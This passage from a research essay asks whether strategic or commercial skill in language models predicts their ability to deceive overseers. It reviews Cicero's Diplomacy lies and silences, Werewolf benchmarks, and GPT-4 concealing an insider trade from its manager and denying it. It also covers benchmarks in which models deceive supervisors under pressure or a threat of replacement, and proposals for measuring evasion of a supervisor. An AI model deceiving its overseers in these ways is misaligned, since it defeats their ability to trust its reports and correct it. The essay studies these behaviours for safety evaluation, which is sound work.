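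A specialist and a general model can reach similar scores in very different ways. The Marketplace specialist scored 0.838 on Marketplace, a little above GPT-5.1's 0.767. On Job Interview, the specialist scored 0.371 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.596. Someone who knew only the Marketplace results would have expected the specialist to do at least as well on Job Interview. GPT-5.1 learned to bargain as part of much broader training, so its bargaining score is a better sign of what else it can do. Companies mostly put general models like this in charge of purchasing.

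Model size may also matter. Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers with between 2.3 and 31 billion parameters. With identical settings, the gain rose from almost nothing in the smallest model to 0.078 in the largest, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. Part of this difference was due to the settings, because the smallest model also improved when each training step was larger. Only two of eight trained sellers clearly improved at selling used cars, which had been kept out of training, although these negotiations had the same structure as the ones used in training. With 128 negotiations per seller, the test could easily have missed modest gains, so we can't tell from it whether skill carries over more widely in larger models.

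None of these experiments included an overseer. The SocialRL model learned to keep secrets from a seller on behalf of its principal, but nobody tested whether it would then give the principal a truthful account of the negotiation. Researchers could test every specialist and the untrained model for evasion, and add the results to the table as a seventh column. The most informative result would come from the version that learned to predict its counterpart's next action, because its training demonstrably improved a skill that evasion requires.

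## Diplomacy and Werewolf: winning without deceiving well

Deceit matters much more in some games than in haggling over a price, so those games might better show whether good planners are also good deceivers. The best-studied example is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the European powers before the First World War. A player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each turn, players talk privately and can promise one another anything, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so two allies can take territory that neither could take alone. Players start roughly equal and need allies to get ahead, but they are all competing for the same win, so alliances tend to end in betrayal.

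Researchers therefore expected that a winning system would need to combine planning, persuasion and well-timed betrayal. AI had already beaten people at chess, Go and poker, but talking to the opponent achieves nothing in those games. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* used Diplomacy as an abstract stand-in for real negotiations.

### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's Cicero, from 2022, was the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a human level. It is old, and its language model has only 2.7 billion parameters, but it is useful here because Meta built its planning and dialogue as separate parts.

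*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero chooses its moves and messages. A planning module predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's orders. It passes the planned moves to the language model, which writes messages to match them. Filters then discard any message that is nonsensical, contradicts the plan or would lower Cicero's expected result. The planner takes account of what other players say, but it considers only how messages affect the current turn, so it can't plan to win someone's trust now and exploit it years later in the game.

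Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. But the scores don't show whether it won by talking well or moving its units well.

### Matching messages to moves

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They trained a program to extract the moves mentioned in each message so they could compare players' words with their actions. They also asked human players to enter their planned orders before each round of talks, and recorded Cicero's internal plans for the same purpose.

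Let *a* be a move mentioned in a message, *I* the orders a player intended before the talks and *F* the orders that player finally gave. Then:

- A player who agreed to make move *a* has broken a commitment if *a* ∉ *F*.
- A player to whom someone suggested move *a* has been persuaded if *a* ∈ *F* and *a* ∉ *I*.

For example, suppose England suggests that Germany move to Sweden, and Germany agrees. If Germany had planned to enter the North Sea but goes to Sweden instead, England has persuaded it. If Germany attacks Norway instead, it has broken its commitment.

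Wongkamjan and colleagues first ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The messages were ordinary English, statements about moves only, or random messages from old games. Statements about moves had the largest estimated benefit, about 0.2 supply centres, with an uncertainty interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia, a middling power, added 2.8 centres.

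Cicero's messages made little difference when it played against itself, but they might matter more against people, since copies of Cicero turned out to be hard to persuade. Among humans, talk seems to go with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* that all eight tactics they studied, from discussing moves to apologising, correlated with gains in supply centres. The correlations were small, between .13 and .24, and players in a strong position may have more to talk about.

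### Two dozen games against people

Each of the next 24 games had two to four human players, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of these games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also held more supply centres on average than humans playing the same power. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centres and humans averaged 1.0.

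The humans were ahead on both measures of communication.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans' attempts to persuade other humans succeeded about twice as often as Cicero's. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, as saying that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and reports his view that it wins by choosing good moves.

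The persuasion rates are better evidence about ability than the broken commitments. Meta had tried to make Cicero honest, so a low rate of broken promises may only show that the training worked, but nobody had tried to make it unpersuasive. However, the players knew that some of their opponents were bots, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a bot. Cicero might have persuaded more people in the original league, where players had no such warning. The forewarned players are more relevant to oversight, since an overseer also knows that it is dealing with an AI.

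Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans, although Cicero broke fewer commitments than humans did. Players also caught only five of the 45 lies that humans admitted telling one another. Cicero attracted suspicion it had done little to deserve, which would be a serious handicap for a system trying to evade an overseer.

The count of broken commitments is rough. When Wongkamjan and colleagues checked their detector, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real cases. It also looked only for specific moves, so it missed players who agreed to an alliance in general terms and didn't mean it.

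It would also have missed one of Cicero's more effective habits, which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*. When Cicero planned to attack someone, every honest message would have revealed the plan, so the filters rejected them all and Cicero went silent. If it still needed the player afterwards, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen their message in time. Players frequently accepted this and kept working with it. Cicero broke no commitment, because it hadn't promised a move. The habit probably needed no planning, since the silence came from a filter and human players often write the same apology after a silence.

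### Did Cicero deceive, and did it need to?

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call Cicero "an expert liar", which seems to contradict all this. They define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth, and they searched the transcripts of Meta's own games for examples. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England to help defend that sea, and once England believed this, it told Germany the move could go ahead. In another, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

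A member of Meta's team had said that Cicero never backstabbed intentionally but sometimes changed its mind. The forum essay *we need to talk about cicero* considers this defence but rejects it. It contrasts someone who has already signed for another flat but lets you believe they will share one with you, and someone who sincerely agrees to share and then gets a job in a different town. Cicero revised its plan after every message, so each promise could have matched its plan when it was sent. But a plan that can reverse within seconds isn't much of a commitment, and England would have been misled either way.

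Park and colleagues' examples convincingly show that Cicero sometimes deceived people. Wongkamjan and colleagues agree, since they counted 53 broken commitments to humans. The two papers mostly answer different questions. A few striking transcripts can show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often it did so or whether it would have lost otherwise. Park and colleagues write in a caption that repeated deception helped Cicero win one game by a wide margin, but their evidence doesn't support this claim, because Cicero might have won that game anyway.

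Deception may still have been useful despite the low rates. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game in the league, so a rate of 0.76% would mean roughly one broken commitment per game. One well-timed betrayal can decide a game of Diplomacy, and Zijlstra points out that lying works only if done sparingly. To measure how much the lies helped, researchers would have to make Cicero keep every promise and see how far its score fell. Andon Labs could run a similar test by forbidding lying in its simulated shops.

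Still, the persuasion rates and the self-play games suggest that Cicero won mainly through its moves. Its strong strategy and weak persuasion count against the idea that strategic skill always brings persuasive skill. But Meta's design made this split likely, because the planning component didn't write the messages.

Planning can also mislead people without language. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk. In one game, it moved into Zijlstra's territory, then repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose. He took this as an offer of friendship and lowered his guard, and Diplodocus immediately attacked. It may not have planned the betrayal from the start, but its moves alone gained an expert's trust.

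### When one model does both

A general language model plans and talks with the same network, so it is a better test of whether one of the two skills can exist without the other. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had 13 such models play the full game without special training. Each played France twenty times against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally scored higher, and scores correlated at .65 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, a general leaderboard based on human preferences. General ability could therefore explain a good part of the differences in score.

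The two best players were OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, but with messages allowed it led by only 0.65, which could easily be chance. o3 had unusually friendly relations with other players even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that this made it less likely to take territory from them. If so, being good at diplomacy slightly hurt its results.

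The evidence for that reversal is thin. The lead changed by about 2.5 points, and the reported p-values imply an uncertainty of nearly 3 points in that change. The comparison also covers only two models, and it doesn't show whether either would have done worse without messages.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%, and the rates had no clear relation to model size. These figures are shares of promises, so they can't be compared with Cicero's share of messages. Models broke most of their promises to support another player's units or join an attack, but kept most promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that models understand which promises would put them at a disadvantage if kept. But doing nothing is also much easier than writing a correct support order,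 and between 6% and 14% of all orders were invalid, so some of the broken promises may have been mistakes.

A separate experiment comes closer to measuring ability, because the models were told what to try. A model played Turkey, with every other power hostile to it, and had to improve its relations using an assigned method. Lying worked in 11% of attempts, more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did well overall, while GPT-4.1-mini almost never succeeded with honest or dishonest arguments. However, the target was always the same small model, so lies that worked on it might not work on other models or people.

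Cicero's split does not clearly reappear in these models. The stronger ones seem better at both playing and persuading, as we would expect if both depended on general ability, but how well they play doesn't predict how often they keep their word. Results were similar in *Age of LLM* (2026), which tested newer models in a different war game. GPT-5.5 came first through consistent play, while bluffing was common among the losers, who made threats they couldn't carry out in 28% of their messages near the end. GPT-5.5 had played only seven matches, and a losing player has more reason to bluff, so this doesn't show that bluffing is a poor strategy.

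### Werewolf, for business and for safety

Werewolf, also called Mafia, depends much more directly on lying. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the rest are villagers who don't know who the werewolves are. The werewolves kill a villager each night, and each day everyone argues and votes to remove one player. The villagers win if they remove all the werewolves before the werewolves make up half the group.

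In February 2026, Google DeepMind added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where models compete. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) gives two reasons. The game tests communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity, which Kelly says AI agents need to work with people in business. It also lets safety researchers test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, without real consequences. The leaderboard gives each model a single rating, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places.

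Both uses are plausible, but one rating can't serve them equally well. A model rated 1,700 as a werewolf and 1,300 as a villager would have the same average, 1,500, as a model with the two ratings reversed. A company that wants its buying agent to notice dishonest suppliers should prefer the better villager, while a safety team should worry more about the better werewolf.

Earlier research suggests that a model can be better at lying than at detecting lies. In one study that *WOLF* (2025) cites, GPT-4 lied convincingly in a similar game, but detection of lies was weak. The *WOLF* benchmark uses Werewolf and scores lying and lie detection separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates each model separately as werewolf and villager. Separate ratings are an improvement, but a werewolf can also win because the villagers reason badly. *WOLF*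 criticises earlier tests for recording who won without recording which statements were lies or whether anyone caught them.

Comparisons with people are hard to interpret as well. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used a language model to identify the two deceivers from transcripts of Mafia games. It named at least one correctly in 52% of attempts when GPT-4o had played and 59% when humans had. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better, but the difference is small for a sample of 35 AI games and 28 human ones, and GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, compared with six for humans. In the few games that reached a fourth day, the detecting model did better against GPT-4o than against humans, so GPT-4o's advantage may not last as evidence builds up.

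Current models are much stronger. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had them play Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Teams of models carried out inventive secret schemes and bluffed on the spot, but Patel also saw limits in their long-term strategy. This is one observer's impression, but it suggests roughly the opposite profile to Cicero, which planned well and bluffed poorly. If that impression is right, a capable deceiver could score too low on a business test that rewards long-term planning.

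To justify the business use, Google DeepMind would need to show that Werewolf ratings predict results in actual business tasks better than a general leaderboard does. The safety use needs separate evidence that models' ratings as werewolves predict how well they evade a real overseer, and do so better than their ratings as villagers. The basic measurements also need checking, since *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of AI dialogue in Chinese Werewolf, notes that the earlier research behind its measures doesn't validate them as measures of AI deception.

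If skills learned in such games carried over to both business and deceiving overseers, that would be a problem, because training models on the games for business would also make them better at deceiving overseers. Training on social games does at least carry over to other social games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to raise a small model's win rate on three unfamiliar games from 39% to 54%.

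### Permission to lie

Villagers resemble overseers more than a wholesaler does in some ways. They know that someone is lying, they compare what players say with how they vote, and they can permanently remove a suspect. A werewolf therefore has to keep up a false story in front of a suspicious audience, and one mistake may get it eliminated. A model dealing with simulated suppliers never faces this pressure.

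But the werewolf's aim comes from the organisers, who assigned the role and want the model to play it well. The model can discuss its plans openly with its partners at night and write them in its private reasoning, because the villagers will never see either. An overseer might read both. To hide an aim from its overseer, a model would have to mislead people in the organisers' position, who in Werewolf already know the aim.

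Werewolf's rules allow lying, so a model's lies in the game are little evidence of whether it would deceive its developer. As in the simulated shops, they show only part of how well it could deceive if it tried. The game could test more of this ability if the organisers added a rule that a werewolf would benefit from breaking, and a referee who reads the private messages and disqualifies anyone caught breaking it. The useful score would then be how often a model broke the rule without the referee noticing, whichever side won.

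## Business tasks in which a supervisor can be deceived

A few experiments give a model commercial work and a supervisor who reads its reports, so its lies can mislead an overseer. In the simulated shops, lies misled only suppliers and rivals.

### The insider tip

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an automated trader at a struggling investment firm. A simulated colleague told GPT-4 about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal, and the model had to explain any trade to its manager.

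*GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarises the results of 300 runs. GPT-4 bought the stock it had been tipped about in about 75% of runs. It left the tip out of its report on about 78% of those trades, and when asked afterwards whether it had known about the merger, it said no about 88% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about half of all runs ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a denial.

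Scheurer and colleagues then varied the instructions and the pressure. The last column of the table multiplies the two before it.

| Condition | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, if it traded | Traded and hid the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discouraged illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |
| No pressure | 0% | – | 0% |

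The same model made all these choices, so the drop from 59% to zero reflects less willingness to make the trade, not less ability to mislead a manager. But discouraging the trade made concealment more likely in the few runs where GPT-4 traded anyway, perhaps because it then had more to hide.

The manager was also easy to fool because the only explanation for the stock purchase came from the trader. GPT-4's reasoning, which the researchers could read, sometimes included its plan to lie. Hobbhahn told BBC News, in *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, that models of the time were not powerful enough to be deceptive "in any meaningful way".

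### Whose motive was it?

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the scenario supplied both the trader's role and its objective, so the experiment shows that GPT-4 could continue a story about a dishonest trader, but not that it had its own motive to deceive. Shkolnikov also imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of its runs would look like a crime and a cover-up, although the machine never chose a false report to mislead anyone.

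*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* raises a similar problem about role-play and suggests investigating it by changing what the target believes and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For example, a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, habit is a more likely explanation than deception.

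Shkolnikov ran a test of this kind on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, using a reconstruction of the trading scenario. The manager asked whether the trader had received inside information, which it had. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model leaned towards denial before it picked an answer:

*q* = P(deny) / (P(deny) + P(admit))

*q* was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager didn't already know about the tip than when she did, even though denial brought no financial gain. Both models' answers therefore depended partly on what she knew. But the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "no" was the dishonest answer, but 8 points and 1 point when the question was reversed so that "yes" was dishonest.

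Keeping track of what an overseer knows is part of evading one, so this result bears on ability more directly than GPT-4's trading rate does. Giving the models a strategy for hiding the tip raised *q* by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with giving them only a motive to hide it. This second result is harder to interpret, because with only a motive the models may have been unable to think of the strategy, or able to but not inclined to use it.

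Shkolnikov's objection is serious if the experiment is used as evidence of what GPT-4 wanted. It matters less for ability, since a fair test of ability would have to give every model the same aim anyway. But such a test would also need a manager who checks, and the manager in this experiment didn't. The experiment mostly measures how readily a model lies when its situation encourages lying.

### Teams of traders

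*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the scenario on seven open models under four kinds of instruction and five kinds of pressure. It compared a single trader with a team of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and reported it.

| | Single trader | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
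| Hid the tip, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, if it hid the tip | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager to the end about twice as often as single traders, almost entirely because they made the illegal trade about twice as often. After the trade, teams and single traders behaved similarly. The 99.8% figure counts false denials whether or not any manager would have believed them, so it doesn't measure how often the deception would succeed.

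Onyame and colleagues then trained the models to be honest, using general examples unrelated to trading. Together with a second stage, in which a small honest model guided the training of larger ones, this cut the teams' rate of lasting deception from 62% to 15%. On three standard tests of maths, science and general knowledge, no model's score fell by more than 3.2 percentage points. Since these scores fell so little, it is much more likely that the models became less willing to deceive than that they lost most of their strategic ability. Instructing the retrained models to deceive the manager would show whether they still could.

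### Fourteen consulting tasks

The insider-trading scenario takes only a few steps. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a longer test, in which a model did 14 linked consulting tasks for a start-up, from analysing the market to planning the launch. GPT-5-mini played the supervisor, accepting each piece of work or sending it back, with at most three attempts per task. It also rated its trust in the model and its satisfaction with the work, both from −1 to 1. Each task had a 50% chance of an added complication, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks.

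At the end, GPT-5 read the whole exchange as an auditor and marked each interaction as deceptive or not. To check its labels, three human experts labelled 155 interactions. Their agreement with the auditor was substantial, at 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Deceptive interactions | Supervisor's trust | Supervisor's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.4% | 0.09 | 0.38 |
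| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | 29.7% | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | 31.3% | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33.5% | −0.21 | 0.16 |
| o3 | 41.4% | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | −0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | −0.75 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 65.2% | −0.68 | −0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.1% | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025) | 79.3% | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Across eleven models, those that needed more interactions to get through the tasks deceived more often, with a correlation of .72 (95% interval about .2 to .9). The deception rate is the share of interactions that involve deception, so a long run doesn't raise it just by offering more chances to lie. Xu and colleagues link the pattern to weaker competence, because a model that can't satisfy the supervisor has to try again and becomes more likely to make something up. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which usually needed only one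 attempt, had the second-lowest rate.

If the deception rate measured strategic skill, we would expect the opposite, with more deception in shorter runs, because a skilled strategist should get its work accepted quickly. Deception may also have lengthened some runs, since the supervisor was instructed to reject work in which it found serious deception. But getting caught is hardly a sign of skill, and a lie that made bad work look finished would have shortened the run.

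Suppose one model finishes a task in 14 interactions and lies in three of them without the supervisor noticing, while another takes 30 interactions, lies in 20 and is caught every time. The second model has the higher deception rate (67% versus 21%), but the first is better at deceiving the supervisor.

The supervisor's ratings fit this interpretation. Across the eleven models in the table, trust and deception correlate at about −.80, so the models that deceived most were generally trusted least. But o3 deceived about twice as often as Claude Sonnet 4, yet the supervisor trusted it more. gpt-oss-120b deceived in three-quarters of its interactions and still left the supervisor fairly satisfied. These two may be better liars than the rest, or their work may have been good enough to make up for the lies.

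The auditor can count only the lies it detects, so a perfect deceiver would score zero. When it judged only the step after each complication, without the full history, it found GPT-4o deceptive in 51% of interactions instead of 64%. It may also count some honest mistakes as deception. Qwen3-235B, for example, cited a file for a figure of 33% that the file didn't contain, which Xu and colleagues treat as a fabrication. The auditor had to find a plausible intent to mislead, but it had no access to the model's private reasoning. Weaker models probably invent figures by accident more often, which could produce some of the correlation with longer runs.

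The study nearly measures both business skill and evasion in the same models, because the supervisor's satisfaction could serve as a business score. But the supervisor lowers that score when it catches a lie, so the two measures aren't independent.

### Four inducements

In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including two that had competed in the vending-machine arena, on three families of tasks. In the first, the model uses tools, some of which fail, and reports what happened. In the second, it writes or repairs code that has to pass tests. The third consists of long jobs with progress reports, in which new facts may overturn earlier work. The 28 professional settings include finance, but also medicine and aviation, so only part of the benchmark is commercial.

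Each of the 1,532 tasks has a neutral version and a version that adds an inducement to deceive but otherwise has the same facts and tools. The inducement can be pressure, such as a threat to replace the model if it misses a deadline; an incentive, such as a better ranking; an opportunity created by weak checks; or a conflict between honesty and another requirement. Claude Fable 5 judged whether the model had misrepresented the information it had, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

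The table gives the percentage of deceptive runs in the neutral version, followed by the percentage with an inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19.1 → 78.4 | 7.2 → 43.5 | 50.5 → 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8 → 80.6 | 4.3 → 21.9 | 21.7 → 99.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5 → 45.5 | 11.1 → 27.3 | 5.5 → 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
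| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1 → 66.6 | 13.2 → 28.0 | 54.7 → 97.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1 → 36.2 | 22.2 → 68.1 | 53.1 → 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |

Grok 4.5 went from almost never deceiving in long tasks to almost always doing so, with no change in its abilities. Xu, Yu and colleagues also combined inducements for Claude Opus 5 in the tool-use tasks. With an incentive alone, it deceived in 58.7% of runs. When they added pressure, conflict and opportunity (weaker checks), the rate fell to 19.3% and outright refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Opus 5 probably deceived less because the situation now looked like an obvious trap or an improper request.

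Xu, Yu and colleagues compared deception rates with capability, measured by scores on the closest public benchmark for each task family. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less when induced. In coding, they had a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, most models' deception rates were so close to 100% that they could hardly vary with capability.

Nine models are too few to establish either trend, but the difference between them has a plausible explanation. A model needs no skill to claim that a failed download succeeded, but it needs some programming ability to get code past a test without solving the problem. If this explains the difference, the link between capability and deception depends on what kind of cheating a task allows, and no single deception rate could measure evasion ability in general.

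Models of similar capability also deceived at very different rates. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar scores on the benchmark for long tasks, but under inducement GLM 5.3-Flash deceived in 94% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In coding, Claude models deceived more than GPT models of about the same skill. Developers' training choices could explain such gaps more easily than strategic ability could.

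Business results don't seem to predict deception rates either, though the evidence is very limited because only three of the nine models have balances from Vending-Bench 2. Of these, Opus 5 earned the most and Terra the least, yet the two deceived about equally often in the long tasks. Sol, whose earnings were between theirs, deceived far less.

### How strong is the evidence?

The loss-of-control review by Uuk and colleagues offers a standard for grading this work. It rates strategic deception "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments. Four gave weak support, two were speculative because their tests had serious flaws, and one gave evidence against it. The rating stayed the same under stricter scoring and rose to "highly plausible" under lenient scoring. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results.

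The negative finding came from a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which leading models largely failed to show consistent, stealthy deception. For a question about ability, this finding should count for more than one-seventh of the evidence, because acting stealthily is closer to evading an overseer than telling a lie is. However, the study tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and AI has advanced too much since then for their failure to be reassuring about current models.

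The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers neither *LH-Deception* nor *DecepEval*. The insider-trading experiment isn't among its seven assessments either. By the same criteria, all three would probably earn a similar grade. *DecepEval* is the most likely of the three to measure deception rather than error, because each model knew the relevant facts and the paired versions differed only in the inducement. But all three use simulated settings and supervisors, so they share the field's general weakness on realism.

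### Measuring success

Almost every rate in these studies shows how often a model lied under circumstances that researchers had arranged. That makes them mostly measures of propensity, as Xu, Yu and colleagues say of their own benchmark. Ability is the second factor in a simple product:

P(evades the supervisor) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, if it tries)

Suppose one model tries to deceive its supervisor in 80% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while another tries in 10% of runs and succeeds in 80% of them. Both evade their supervisor in 8% of runs. A deception rate that counts attempts would be eight times higher for the first model, although the second is much better at deceiving its supervisor.

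To isolate the second factor, researchers would have to tell every model to pursue the same forbidden aim and record refusals separately, because a model that refuses might still be able to succeed. The supervisor would need to compare reports with the underlying records and be able to stop the work. The score would be the share of attempts in which the model achieved its aim before the supervisor noticed or stopped it. Some runs should have no forbidden aim, because a supervisor could catch every lie simply by suspecting every model. These honest runs would also give each model a business score unaffected by lying, so researchers could correlate the two abilities.

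A rougher measure might need no new runs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues have the supervisor's feedback and the auditor's verdicts for eleven models, so they could count how many lies the auditor found and the supervisor missed. This count would leave out any lie that fooled both and cover only the lies that models chose to tell. Still, it could show whether o3 and gpt-oss-120b kept the supervisor's goodwill by lying well or by doing good work.

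## Statistics over many models: one general ability or several

A model that does well on one test usually does well on others, so commercial skill and evasion ability might correlate just because both depend on general ability. Researchers can use the scores of hundreds of models on standard benchmarks to estimate how many separate abilities the tests measure. Nobody seems to have included evasion in such an estimate, but the results show how closely different abilities tend to correlate in language models.

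### What a factor is

Psychologists developed factor analysis to study human intelligence. It starts from the correlations between tests and, in its simplest form, treats a model's score on test *i* as the sum of three parts:

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *g* is the model's general ability, which is the same for every test, and the *loading* *λ*ᵢ is how strongly test *i* depends on it. The specific part *s*ᵢ is a skill that only this test requires, and *e*ᵢ is error, such as luck. Suppose *g* and all the scores have a variance of 1, and the specific parts and errors are unrelated to *g* and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For example, a maths test with a loading of 0.9 and a coding test with a loading of 0.8 would have a correlation of 0.72.

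In practice, researchers start with the observed correlations and look for the loadings that best reproduce them. If one loading per test reproduces them all, a single general factor is enough. If the maths and coding tests correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.72, they would have something in common besides *g*, and the analysis would need another factor. Researchers often choose the number of factors by running the same calculation on random numbers and keeping only the factors that are larger than those the random numbers produce. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for, which is 81% for maths and 64% for coding.

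A general factor doesn't have to be a single ability inside the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) connects the AI results to an old dispute about human intelligence, in which one side held that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of skills. If there were 100 small, unrelated skills and each test drew equally on a random 60 of them, two tests would share 36 skills on average. They would correlate at about 0.6 (36/60), even though no general ability exists.

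Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* draws a similar distinction. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

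The difference matters a lot for evasion because customers aren't asking for models that can evade their overseers. Evasion ability would still rise along with other abilities in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would rise only if training for some other purpose happened to improve it.

### How many factors researchers have found

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. Krakauer used five benchmarks that cover general knowledge, maths, coding and science. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on text versions of tasks that psychologists use to study memory, attention and social reasoning in people. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed benchmarks that test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer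 harmless ones and tell the truth.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variance explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 general benchmarks | 1 | 90% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 general benchmarks | 1 | 75% |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 3 | 47% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 cognitive tasks | 2 | 39% |

According to Krakauer, one component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence test scores. Scores on ordinary AI benchmarks correlate with one another more strongly than human test scores do, probably in part because models differ from one another far more than people do. Hou and colleagues tested models ranging from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and the main dimension in the models' scores correlated at about .80 with the logarithm of model size.

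Hou and colleagues also sorted their tasks into five groups, such as working memory and cognitive control, and checked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one. Those scores improved the prediction by only about 3%, which could be chance, and 15% of all possible groupings did at least as well. Simulations suggested that the check would usually have detected groups as distinct as those in human data. So we can't assume that two tests measure the same ability in a language model just because psychologists or AI researchers give them the same label.

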